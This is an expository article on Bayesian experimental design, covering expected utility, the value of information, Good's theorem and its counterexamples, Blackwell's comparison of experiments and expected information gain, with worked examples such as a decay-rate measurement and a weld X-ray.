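# Bayesian experimental design: choosing measurements by expected utility

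## What has to be specified before an experiment can be chosen

Bayesian experimental design is a way of calculating what to measure, and when or where to measure it. The experimenter expresses her uncertainty about some quantity as probabilities, uses them to predict what each available experiment might show, and picks the one whose results would be most useful on average. The approach comes from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to unknown constants, such as a decay rate, and revises them as data arrive. Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, based their review on decision theory, which treats running an experiment as an action with uncertain consequences. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, report that the approach has worked in fields including psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering.

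An experimenter wants to measure the decay rate θ of a signal that fades exponentially, such as the magnetisation of a sample in a nuclear magnetic resonance experiment. The signal starts at height A and falls to A·e^(−θt) after a time t. Its lifetime, 1/θ, is the time it takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting height. Every reading is noisy, and she can take only a limited number. In *MaxEnt Queries and Sequential Sampling*, Riegler and Caticha describe two ways to choose the reading times badly. Readings taken far beyond the lifetime record mostly noise, while readings all taken well within it measure a signal that has hardly changed.

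*Optimal and Adaptive Bayesian Sampling for Non-Linear Parameter Estimation under White Noise* (Bosch and Plenio, 2026) derives the best times for the readings. If the readings have to be evenly spaced, the last should fall about two lifetimes after the start. If the experimenter can take many readings and place them freely, about one in five should be at time zero, to fix the starting height, and the rest near 1.28 lifetimes. This schedule reduces the uncertainty about the rate by roughly a quarter compared with the evenly spaced one.

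Both recipes give times in units of the lifetime, which nobody knows yet. She could work out when to sample if she had data, but she gets data only by sampling. She therefore has to choose based on what she believes beforehand, and she needs a way to score an experiment before seeing its result.

### The ingredients

A simplified version of the decay problem contains everything the calculation needs. The starting height is 1, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and the experimenter knows that the rate is either 1 or 2 per hour. She may take only one reading. Riegler and Caticha used this starting height and noise level in their simulations.

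The *design*, ξ, is everything about the experiment that she can set. Here it is one number, the time of the reading. In other experiments it might be a set of doses or the flight path of an aircraft carrying instruments. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) even counts a computationally demanding simulation as an experiment when its output is used to calibrate a simpler model. The calculation only ranks the designs that people are prepared to run, so some choices are made outside it, such as whether a placebo is ethical in a clinical trial, a question Chaloner and Verdinelli mention.

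The *parameter*, θ, is the unknown, in this case the rate. It can also be something less tangible, such as a future prediction.

The *prior*, p(θ), is the probability she gives to each value of θ before seeing the data. Let it be 0.5 for each rate. In practice a prior often comes from similar earlier work. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a University of Minnesota laboratory that had run 54 similar experiments on one drug to find the dose that kills half the mice, usually with ten mice at each of six doses. The 54 estimates show how much that dose varies from batch to batch, so they supply a prior for the next experiment.

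The *likelihood*, p(y | θ, ξ), is the probability of an outcome y if the parameter is θ and the design is ξ. It is the experimenter's model of the experiment. In the example it is a bell curve centred on e^(−θt). For a reading at 0.7 hours, the centre is 0.497 if the rate is 1 and 0.247 if the rate is 2.

Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the *predictive distribution*:

p(y | ξ) = ∫ p(y | θ, ξ) p(θ) dθ

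This is the probability assigned to each outcome before the experiment. (With only two possible rates, the integral is a sum of two terms.) It already provides much of the case for or against a design. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (Tarek, 2026) gives the example of a drug that the body clears within a day. The modeller may be quite unsure how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, but still be confident that almost none will be left in the blood after 48 hours. Measuring at 48 hours would only confirm that prediction, whereas in the first 24 hours different rates produce visibly different concentrations.

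Once the outcome is in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*, the probabilities she should hold afterwards:

p(θ | y, ξ) = p(y | θ, ξ) p(θ) / p(y | ξ)

Suppose she measures at 0.7 hours and reads 0.40. The likelihood of that reading is 2.50 if the rate is 1 and 1.23 if the rate is 2. (These are densities, so they can exceed 1.) The predictive density is 0.5 × 2.50 + 0.5 × 1.23 = 1.87, so the posterior probability of the slower rate is 0.5 × 2.50 / 1.87 = 0.67. If her prior probability for the slower rate had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same reading would have raised it to only 0.18.

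The time of the reading matters at least as much as the prior. If she measures at 0.7 hours and the reading exactly equals the value expected under the slower rate, the probability of that rate rises from 0.50 to 0.96. At three hours, the same match raises it only to 0.53.

Finally, she has to say what the knowledge is for. The *terminal action*, a, is what she does when measuring is over; here she names one of the two rates. The *loss*, ℓ(θ, a), measures how bad it is to have done a when the truth is θ, say 0 for naming the right rate and 1 for naming the wrong one. *Utility* is the negative of loss, so more is better, and it can also include the cost of the experiment. Lindley (1977), in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, held that inference ends with the posterior. A decision also needs a list of actions and a utility, though every decision about θ starts from the same posterior.

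The purpose of an experiment has to be specified because different purposes call for different designs. For evenly spaced readings of a decaying signal, Riegler and Caticha found that the decay rate is easiest to estimate when the last reading falls at about two lifetimes, while the starting height is easiest to estimate from readings taken as early as possible. Real experiments often have several purposes. Chaloner and Verdinelli re-examine a study in which an experimenter gave horses the drug theophylline and drew blood at 18 times. The quantities of interest included the highest concentration, when it occurred and the total area under the concentration curve.

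### The general formula

These ingredients combine into the expected utility of a design:

U(ξ) = ∫∫ u(ξ, y, θ) p(y | θ, ξ) p(θ) dθ dy

The expected utility of a design ξ is the average of u(ξ, y, θ), the utility of running ξ and observing outcome y when the true parameter value is θ. This average covers all parameter values, weighted by how plausible each one is, p(θ), and all outcomes, weighted by their probability given that value and the design, p(y | θ, ξ). The experimenter runs the design with the highest expected utility.

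The terminal action seems to have vanished from the formula, but it sits inside u. For each outcome y she will take the action with the smallest expected loss under the posterior; call it a(y, ξ). Then u(ξ, y, θ) = −ℓ(θ, a(y, ξ)), less any cost. Chaloner and Verdinelli write the step out:

U(ξ) = ∫ max over a of [ ∫ u(a, θ, ξ, y) p(θ | y, ξ) dθ ] p(y | ξ) dy

The maximum is inside the integral over y because the experimenter chooses the action after seeing the outcome, so her choice can depend on it. If she had to choose beforehand, no experiment could help her.

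In the decay example the best action is to name whichever rate predicts a signal closer to the reading. At 0.7 hours that means naming the slower rate when the reading is above 0.372, halfway between the two predictions. If the rate really is 1, noise pushes the reading below that line with probability 0.11. If it is 2, noise pushes the reading above the line equally often. Averaged over both rates, the chance of error is 0.11, so U = −0.11. Here is the same calculation for three possible times:

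| Time of reading (hours) | Signal if rate is 1 | Signal if rate is 2 | Chance of naming the wrong rate | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.497 | 0.247 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 3.0 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.41 | −0.41 |

A reading at time zero scores −0.50, no better than a coin toss, because the signal is 1 whatever the rate. The exact optimal time is 0.69 hours, between the two candidate lifetimes of half an hour and one hour.

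The average over y may surprise anyone who knows Bayesian statistics, because Bayesians usually refuse to consider data that did not occur. In *The Early Statistical Years*, an interview published by Fienberg (2008), the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gives the example of nine failures followed by one success. The experimenter may have planned ten trials, or she may have planned to stop at the first success. The likelihood is (1 − p)⁹p in both cases, where p is the chance of success, so the Bayesian conclusion is the same, whereas the standard tests of the time gave different answers. Chaloner and Verdinelli call planning the only situation in which a Bayesian can meaningfully average over possible data. At that stage nobody has seen the data, and the Bayesian rule is to average over whatever is unknown.

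We average over θ because the probability of each outcome depends on θ, and usually the utility does too. Classical methods based on Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the likelihood responds to the parameter, often use a single best guess for θ instead when the model is nonlinear. But a single guess can fail badly. When the starting height is known, one reading measures a decay rate most precisely if taken one lifetime after the start, so an experimenter who guesses a rate of 0.2 per hour will measure at five hours. If the rate is in fact 1 per hour, the signal by then is 0.007, under a tenth of the noise. Averaging over the prior counts that possibility against the late reading in proportion to its probability.

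The double average is hard to compute. Loredo remarks in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* that design combines the integrals over parameters that make Bayesian statistics laborious with the integrals over possible data familiar from frequentist statistics.

The prior p(θ) in the formula does not depend on the design ξ. Huan and colleagues always assume this, and Rainforth and colleagues call it the usual assumption. The prior describes the world before the experiment, and planning to look at three hours instead of one does not make the signal decay faster. The design changes only what the experimenter can see, which the likelihood describes. The assumption would need to be reconsidered if the experiment altered the quantity under study, or if whoever proposed the design knew something about θ that the experimenter did not, because the choice of design would then be evidence about θ.

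The formula also uses the prior twice. The prior weights the possible truths when the experimenter plans, and it is the starting point for the posterior when she analyses the data. Tarek separates these into a designer's prior and a modeller's prior. Someone planning a trial might, for instance, choose the dose using a prior based on promising early results, but analyse the data with a more sceptical prior that outsiders would accept.

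### Where the framework came from

The early theory of experimental design grew out of farming trials. According to Huan and colleagues, Ronald Fisher and his collaborators worked out in the 1930s how to arrange plots to make a statistical test as sensitive as possible, and Abraham Wald formally defined a design's efficiency in 1943. Neither approach used a prior.

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Lindley used Claude Shannon's measure of information from communication theory to measure how much an experiment could be expected to add to what the experimenter already knew. He had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to inform a particular decision.

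Decision-making entered the subject through Harvard's business school, where Robert Schlaifer, a classical historian by training, had to teach statistics. By Raiffa's account, Schlaifer concluded from the standard works that they did not address a businessman's main problem, how to decide under uncertainty. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) set out to apply utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. It represents the problem as a tree with four moves, the second and fourth determined by chance: the decision maker picks an experiment, or none; the outcome is observed; the decision maker picks a terminal act; and the true parameter is revealed.

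Lindley recast the scheme as a general argument about design in a 1972 book, and Chaloner and Verdinelli built their 1995 review around that argument. They showed that many separately proposed criteria, including Lindley's information measure, follow from the general formula with different choices of the utility function u. This also eased an old complaint, raised in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), that theory tells scientists to start from a utility function when they seldom have a clear one. A scientist who only wants to learn can use information as the utility. *Modeling the Modeler* (2024) supplies axioms for this kind of experimenter, which it describes as missing from the earlier work.

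Practice lagged behind theory. Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of almost no case where anyone had formally used Bayesian ideas to design a real experiment before running it.

The field goes by several names, partly because separate communities came to it with different experiments in mind. Statisticians speak of *optimal design*, a term that also covers methods without a prior. *Adaptive design* refers to experiments done in stages, where each outcome helps to choose the next measurement. Loredo, an astronomer, called his version adaptive exploration. In machine learning, where the measurement is often a training example, choosing which examples to learn from is called *active learning*. Riegler and Caticha, who came to the problem from physics, noticed that their rule for timing the next reading resembled what neural network researchers then called query learning. Researchers still disagree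 about the field's boundaries. Rainforth and colleagues list Bayesian optimisation, the search for the maximum of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, as a special case of adaptive design, while Huan and colleagues class it as a related but different problem.

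## How a final decision gives an experiment its value

The expected utility of a design depends on the final action the experimenter will take after seeing the results, so she works backwards. She finds the best final action for each possible outcome, averages the losses over the outcomes, and then compares designs. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, use the same procedure to choose training data for predictive models. They cite Lindley for its assumption that the experimenter will act optimally once the results are in.

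### Two tests and one question

Suppose θ is one of four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the experimenter must say whether it is state 1. A right answer has utility 1 and loss 0, and a wrong answer has utility 0 and loss 1. Before answering, she may run one of two error-free tests. Test A separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, and test B separates state 1 from the other three.

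| Test and outcome | Probability of outcome | Probability of state 1 afterwards | Best answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0.25 | "not 1" | 0.75 |
| A: state 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 0.5 |
| A: state 3 or 4 | 0.5 | 0 | "not 1" | 1 |
| B: state 1 | 0.25 | 1 | "1" | 1 |
| B: state 2, 3 or 4 | 0.75 | 0 | "not 1" | 1 |

With test A she is right with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, the same as with no test. With test B she is always right. So B is worth 0.25 to her and A is worth nothing.

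Test A does change her beliefs. Half the time it doubles the probability of state 1, and half the time it rules state 1 out. But even when the probability has doubled, "not 1" is as good an answer as "1", so no outcome of A gives her a reason to drop the answer she would have given anyway. Shannon's measure of information ranks the tests the other way round, with 1 bit for A and 0.811 bits for B. (One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.)

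The *value of an experiment* is the expected fall in loss that it brings:

V(ξ) = min over a of E[ℓ(θ, a)] − E_y[ min over a of E[ℓ(θ, a) | y, ξ] ]

The first term is the loss she expects if she acts now, on the prior alone. The second is the loss she expects if she runs ξ, sees the outcome y and then acts, with E_y averaging over the predictive distribution. Since the first term is the same for every design, ranking equally costly designs by V gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.

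No experiment can be worth more than learning θ itself. That ceiling, the *value of perfect information*, is

min over a of E[ℓ(θ, a)] − E[ min over a of ℓ(θ, a) ]

The ceiling on an experiment's value is 0.25 in the four-state problem, and test B reaches it. In the decay problem, where the experimenter must decide which of two equally likely rates is true, the ceiling is 0.5. A reading at 0.1 hours is worth 0.17, one at 0.7 hours 0.39, and one at three hours 0.09. The ceiling depends only on the prior and the loss, so the experimenter can calculate it before anyone has proposed an experiment.

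A test that sometimes gives the wrong result can be informative and still have no value. Suppose test B gives the correct result with probability q, whatever the state. At q = 0.7, a positive result raises the probability of state 1 from 0.25 to 0.44, but "not 1" is still the better answer, so the test is worth nothing. A positive result can change the experimenter's answer only when q exceeds 0.75, and the test is then worth q − 0.75. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works out the same problem for someone who starts with even odds between two states, for whom the test is worth q − 0.5. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time is therefore worth 0.30 to that person but only 0.05 to the experimenter, who is already 75 per cent sure of "not 1".

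### Cost, and when to stop

The *net value* of an experiment is V(ξ) minus the experiment's cost, both measured in the same units as the loss. If a wrong answer costs £1,000, the decay reading at 0.7 hours is worth £390, and the experimenter should take it if it costs less than that. When no available experiment has a positive net value, she should stop measuring and act. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) posed the general problem in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, where at each stage the decision maker either stops and takes a definite action or pays to continue sampling.

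Suppose each decay reading adds 0.05 to her loss and a wrong answer adds 1. She takes one reading at 0.7 hours. If it is 0.497, the signal expected under the slower rate, the probability of that rate is 0.96 and her expected loss from a wrong answer is 0.04. Another reading could reduce that loss by at most 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 it would add, so she stops. If the first reading is 0.40, the slower rate has probability 0.67 and her expected loss from a wrong answer is 0.33. A second reading at 0.7 hours would reduce that to about 0.10 on average. She takes it because the reduction of 0.23 is larger than 0.05.

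An experimenter who weighs cost against value one measurement at a time can stop too early. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* has an exercise with two equally likely states and a test that is right three times in four. One run lets her name the state correctly with probability 0.75. A second independent run does not raise this probability, because she keeps her answer if the results agree and is back to even odds if they disagree. But if she runs the test three times and goes with the majority, she is right with probability 0.84. An exact stopping rule therefore has to account for more than one future measurement.

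Another exercise in the same book, based on work by Meyer, proposes that she skew the second test towards the state that the first run favoured. At the greatest skew allowed, the second test always points to the favoured state if that state is true, and half the time if it is false, so a contrary result proves that the favoured state is false. Two runs arranged like this identify the true state with probability 0.875, which is better than three runs of the original test.

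### Measuring uncertainty by what it costs

DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, approached the same quantity from the side of uncertainty. He supposed that a non-negative number could describe how uncertain any set of beliefs is, and defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in that number. Someone who knows the available actions and their losses does not have to invent such a number, because the loss determines it. It is the expected loss of the best terminal action under beliefs p:

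h(p) = min over a of E_p[ℓ(θ, a)]

Huang and colleagues call this the *generalised entropy*, and with it the value of an experiment becomes

V(ξ) = h(prior) − E_y[ h(posterior after y) ]

For the question "is θ state 1?", the generalised entropy is the smaller of the probability of state 1 and the combined probability of the other three states. If the final decision is an estimate of θ with squared-error loss, the best estimate is the mean of the current beliefs about θ, and the generalised entropy is their variance. For a Gaussian prior with variance 4 and a reading with noise variance 1, the variance falls from 4 to 0.8, so the value of the reading is 3.2. Log loss, which is −log of the probability given to the truth, yields Shannon entropy.

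A single outcome can leave her more uncertain than before. If test A leaves states 1 and 2 possible, her generalised entropy doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. *Changes in Utility as Information* defines the information in an actual outcome as the change in achievable utility. It notes that this information can be negative and describes that as a common experience.

A test cannot raise the average of h over outcomes, because h is concave. The expected loss of any fixed action is a straight-line function of the probabilities, and the lowest of several straight lines can only bend downwards. Plotted against the probability of state 1, h rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 0.5 at even odds, then falls in a straight line back to 0. Test A moves her probability of state 1 from 0.25 to either 0 or 0.5. Both points lie on the rising line, so the average of h does not change. Test B moves her probability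 to 0 or 1, where h is zero.

Conversely, according to *Changes in Utility as Information*, every suitably regular concave measure of uncertainty corresponds to some decision problem. A scientist who picks such a measure because it seems sensible has therefore also picked a decision problem, even if she can't describe it.

DeGroot also studied a different stopping rule, under which the experimenter keeps measuring until her uncertainty falls to a set level. She doesn't have to put a price on a measurement, but she can overspend. With the level set at 0.01 in the decay problem, a first reading of 0.497 would lead her to pay 0.05 for another reading when certainty was worth only 0.04.

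### Why free evidence cannot hurt on average

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free evidence never has a negative expected value. Let a₀ be the best action under the prior. For every outcome y,

min over a of E[ℓ(θ, a) | y] ≤ E[ℓ(θ, a₀) | y]

because a₀ is one of the actions over which the left side takes its minimum. Now average both sides over y. The left side becomes the expected loss of deciding after the experiment. The right side becomes E[ℓ(θ, a₀)], the loss of deciding now, because the posteriors, averaged over all the outcomes, give back the prior. So V(ξ) is at least zero. It is exactly zero when a₀ is still among the best actions after every possible outcome, as "not 1" is after test A.

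The result applies to the average calculated before the outcome is known. A free decay reading at 0.7 hours still points to the wrong rate 11 per cent of the time.

Good was answering the philosophical question of why anyone should collect evidence instead of ignoring it, and others had answered it before him. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the answer on two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that Leonard Savage proved another in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson to these precedents.

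### Where the guarantee fails

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false when stated without its premises. The proof is valid, but it assumes a lot about the experimenter and her surroundings.

The proof's most obvious assumption is that measuring is free and changes nothing else. A price is easy to subtract, but a measurement that alters the thing measured is harder to deal with. Skyrms illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott then asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The proof assumes that the same actions, with the same losses, are available before and after the experiment, but Costello can no longer light the match.

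Other people's responses to information can also take actions away. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which lists the known failures of the theorem, credits Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such responses can leave people worse off. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and one crop will fail, with an equal chance of it being either. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the money they receive, so each extra pound adds less utility. If they agree to share the surviving harvest, each gets 50, with a utility of 7.07. Now suppose a free public forecast will reveal whose crop will fail before they sign the agreement. The lucky farmer will then refuse to share, so before the forecast each faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, with an expected utility of 5. Neither can avoid this loss by ignoring the forecast, because the other will hear it too.

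Good's proof also assumes that the experimenter's choice of action is not evidence about θ. Normally an experimenter's final report has no bearing on the decay rate, but philosophers have built cases in which the action and the state are linked. In Newcomb's problem, a psychologist has predicted whether you will take only an opaque box or take it together with a transparent box holding $1,000. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Suppose her predictions are right 60 per cent of the time. An evidential decision theorist, who judges an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes, takes only the opaque box, expecting $600,000 against $401,000 for taking both. Skyrms adds the option of looking inside the opaque box for free before choosing. After looking, the evidential theorist would take both boxes, because the contents are then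 known and taking both adds $1,000. The theorist foresees this and knows that people who take both usually find the opaque box empty, and so declines to look.

Some people think an experimenter with little information should use *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability distributions instead of one. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* credits Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) with showing that the theorem can then fail. It can also fail for an improper prior, such as a flat one over the whole number line, which does not add up to a finite total.

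An example shows how sets of probabilities cause the trouble. Someone has tossed a fair coin and a drawing pin. The experimenter can take a bet that pays 1 if the coin landed heads, or accept a sure 0.4. She judges each option by its worst expected payoff over her set of probabilities, so without more information she takes the bet, which is worth 0.5. A friend then offers to tell her, for free, whether the two "matched", meaning heads with the pin's point up or tails with it down. All she knows about the pin is that its chance of landing point up is between 0.1 and 0.9. If they matched, the probability of heads equals the pin's chance of landing point up. If they did not, it equals the pin's chance of landing point down. Either way, she now gives heads a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The bet's worst expected payoff falls to 0.1, so she takes the sure 0.4. Hearing the answer therefore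 leaves her with 0.4 instead of 0.5, and she could have predicted this beforehand. This spreading of the probabilities after relevant evidence is called *dilation*, and *When Ignorance Is Bliss* argues that it can be better to ignore the evidence that causes it.

The remark cannot hurt her if she can decide in advance to bet regardless of what her friend says, and then keep to that decision. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a general version for agents who judge options by the worst case. Free information can have negative value if the agent has to act on it, but not if policies that ignore it are available. The paper points out that people who decide which research to fund are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence, so this problem does not affect their calculations. But once the experimenter with the coin has heard the remark, she should abandon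 her plan according to her own rule.

Finally, the proof requires her to be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is sure that his captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. He has good reason to refuse the experiment. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even someone who is merely unsure that she will update correctly may be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence, and Neth thinks there are good reasons to be unsure.

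Suppose test B is perfect, but the experimenter expects to take its result the wrong way round with probability r. She will then answer correctly with probability 1 − r, so the test is worth 0.25 − r, which is negative once r exceeds 0.25. An unreliable instrument never makes a test's value negative, because she can allow for its error rate and at worst ignore the result. Her own misreading can, because she cannot allow for a mistake she will not notice.

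Skyrms also shows that the theorem needs less than strict updating by Bayes' rule. The decision maker need not learn any definite proposition, as long as she trusts her later probabilities in advance. For example, her current probability for a claim, supposing that she will later give it 0.8, must be 0.8, and the same must hold for every other claim and value. The captor's worm breaks this condition because the prisoner, supposing that he will end up sure of one result, now concludes that the experiment showed the opposite. Even when every premise holds, the decision maker averages over her own predictive distribution, so a false model can make an experiment look worth more than it is.

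### Experiments that are better for every loss

So far the value of an experiment has depended on the loss, but an experimenter may not yet know how her results will be used. She might hope that one experiment is better than another whatever the loss. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition of this from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Experiment A is *more informative* than experiment B if, for every set of actions and losses, a decision maker using A can achieve every combination of expected losses across the states that she could achieve using B.

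Blackwell's theorem gives a test for this that does not mention losses. An experiment is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce its outcome by taking the other's outcome and scrambling it, without knowing θ:

p₂(y₂ | θ) = Σ g(y₂ | y₁) p₁(y₁ | θ), summed over the outcomes y₁

Here g(y₂ | y₁) is the probability of turning outcome y₁ into y₂, and it must be the same for every θ. The theorem is that the first experiment is more informative than the second exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

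One half of the proof is easy. If the second experiment is a garbling of the first, the decision maker can run the first, scramble the outcome herself and act as she would have acted after the second. She does equally well this way, so the first experiment is at least as good whatever the loss.

For the other half, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* uses a short argument by de Oliveira. Each way of responding to an experiment's outcomes gives a table of the probability of each action in each state. The tables she can achieve with the first experiment form a convex set, since she can randomise between two ways of responding. If the second experiment allowed a table outside this set, a plane would separate that table from the set, and the plane's coefficients would be payoffs under which the second experiment did better. So if the first experiment is better for every loss, it must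 allow every table that the second allows. One such table results when her action is to announce the second experiment's outcome. To achieve this table with the first experiment, she has to turn its outcomes into those of the second without knowing θ, which is a garbling.

In 1951 Blackwell could prove this half only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. The theorem, like Good's, assumes a Bayesian decision maker. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) considers people who make decisions based on distorted beliefs and evaluates their choices using the correct beliefs. For them, a garbled experiment can be more useful than the original, unless their updating rule belongs to a class that is essentially equivalent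 to Bayesian updating.

The theorem applies to the decay problem with two candidate rates. The noise is the same at every time, so how well a reading distinguishes the rates depends only on the gap between their predicted signals, which is widest at 0.69 hours. The experimenter can turn a reading at that time into the equivalent of one from any other time by shrinking and shifting it until the predicted signals match, then adding noise. A reading at 0.69 hours is therefore best for every loss and every prior on the two rates.

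This no longer holds with a third candidate rate. If the rate may be 1, 2 or 3 per hour, the signals for 1 and 2 are furthest apart at 0.69 hours, and those for 2 and 3 at 0.41 hours. Someone who cares mainly about telling 2 from 3 should measure earlier, so neither time is better for every loss. The same is true of most pairs of experiments.

Tests A and B are such a pair. To produce B's outcome from A's, she would have to distinguish state 1 from state 2, and A gives the same outcome for both. To produce A's outcome from B's, she would have to distinguish state 2 from state 3, which B cannot do. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so each must win for some loss. Changing the question is enough to find one:

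| Question | Right with no test | Right after A | Right after B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is θ state 1? | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Is θ state 1 or 2? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Which state is θ? | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) describes a measure of how badly such a ranking fails, which the statistician Lucien Le Cam called *deficiency*. It measures how closely the best possible garbling of one experiment can imitate the other. However she scrambles the result of A or B, there is some state in which her imitation of the other test is wrong at least half the time.

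If the loss is fixed, she can still compare experiments without choosing a prior. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, uses one fixed measure of uncertainty and ranks one experiment above another when the first leaves less expected uncertainty under every prior. For the question "is θ state 1?", test B ranks above test A because B leaves no uncertainty under any prior.

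*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) compares decision problems rather than experiments. It shows that one problem gives every experiment at least as high a value as another problem does only if the first amounts to the second with a further, separate decision added. An experiment's value is then the sum of its values for the two parts. For example, an experimenter who has to answer both "is θ state 1?" and "is θ state 1 or 2?", with a separate payoff for each, values test A at 0 + 0.5 and test B at 0.25 + 0.25, so she has no reason to prefer either.

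## Information gain as the utility

Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of experiments unranked, so an experimenter with no particular loss in mind needs another way to compare them. Lindley's measure is the *expected information gain*, or EIG, the amount by which an experiment can be expected to reduce her Shannon entropy about θ:

EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − E_y[ H[p(θ | y, ξ)] ]

Here H[p] = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ), summed over the values of θ, is the Shannon entropy of the distribution p. If θ is continuous, an integral over its density replaces the sum. Entropy is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.443 bits. Rainforth and colleagues say that EIG is the most common objective in Bayesian design and typically performs best.

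### Four forms of the same quantity

An inspector takes an X-ray of a weld. Let θ be 1 if the weld is sound and 0 if it is cracked. Her prior probability that it is sound is 0.9. A cracked weld always shows a dark line on the X-ray, and a sound weld shows one with probability 1/9.

The line appears with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. If it does, the probability that the weld is sound drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If it does not, the weld is certainly sound. Her entropy starts at 0.469 bits and rises to 1 bit after a line or falls to zero after a clean image. Her expected entropy after the X-ray is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 bits, so the expected gain is 0.269 bits, even though one X-ray in five leaves her less certain.

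The formula has three other forms. Both entropies are averages of −log p, and the posteriors, averaged over the outcomes, give back the prior. The two terms therefore merge into one:

EIG(ξ) = E[ log ( p(θ | y, ξ) / p(θ) ) ]

The average is over θ and y together. For a fixed y, the average over θ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from prior to posterior, which measures how much that outcome changes her beliefs. So EIG is also the expected value of this divergence over y.

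By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals p(y, θ | ξ) / ( p(y | ξ) p(θ) ), which is the joint probability of outcome and parameter divided by the probability they would have if they were independent. The average of its logarithm is the *mutual information* between them. Mutual information is symmetric, so on average she learns as much about the weld from the X-ray as she would learn about the X-ray from the state of the weld.

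The ratio also equals p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ), and splitting that logarithm gives the last form:

EIG(ξ) = H[p(y | ξ)] − E_θ[ H[p(y | θ, ξ)] ]

The first term is the entropy of the predictive distribution. The second is the expected entropy of the noise, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if she knew θ. A line has predictive probability 0.2, so the first term is 0.722 bits. The image has zero entropy if the weld is cracked and 0.503 bits if it is sound, so the expected noise entropy is 0.9 × 0.503 = 0.453 bits. The difference is again 0.269 bits.

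This form is often the easiest to use. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses it to choose which examples a classifier should learn from. The model's unknown is a whole function, whose entropy is poorly defined, but each outcome is just yes or no. The paper calls the criterion Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because a design scores highly when each parameter value predicts the outcome confidently and different values predict different outcomes.

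### The information in a single outcome

The forms agree on average, but the fall in entropy and the divergence differ for each outcome of the X-ray:

| Outcome | Probability | Probability that the weld is sound | Entropy afterwards (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| No line | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.152 |
| Average | – | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

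The line leaves the inspector more uncertain, so its utility is negative when measured by the fall in entropy. The divergence instead gives the line a higher utility than a clean image, because the line overturns a confident belief, while a clean image only confirms what the inspector already thought likely.

*Changes in Utility as Information* rejects the change in achievable utility as the measure of a single outcome because it can be negative. An observation that spreads out the posterior is a warning that the prior may have been misleading, and nobody should regret having it. The paper instead proposes measuring how much better, under the posterior, the new best action is than the one the decision maker would have taken without the data. This quantity is never negative. It equals the divergence for the log score and the squared shift in the mean for squared-error loss.

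The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, averaged over outcomes, equals the average reduction in entropy, so both measures favor the same design. The choice of measure can matter after the experiment, because a divergence far above its expected value is a reason to check the model.

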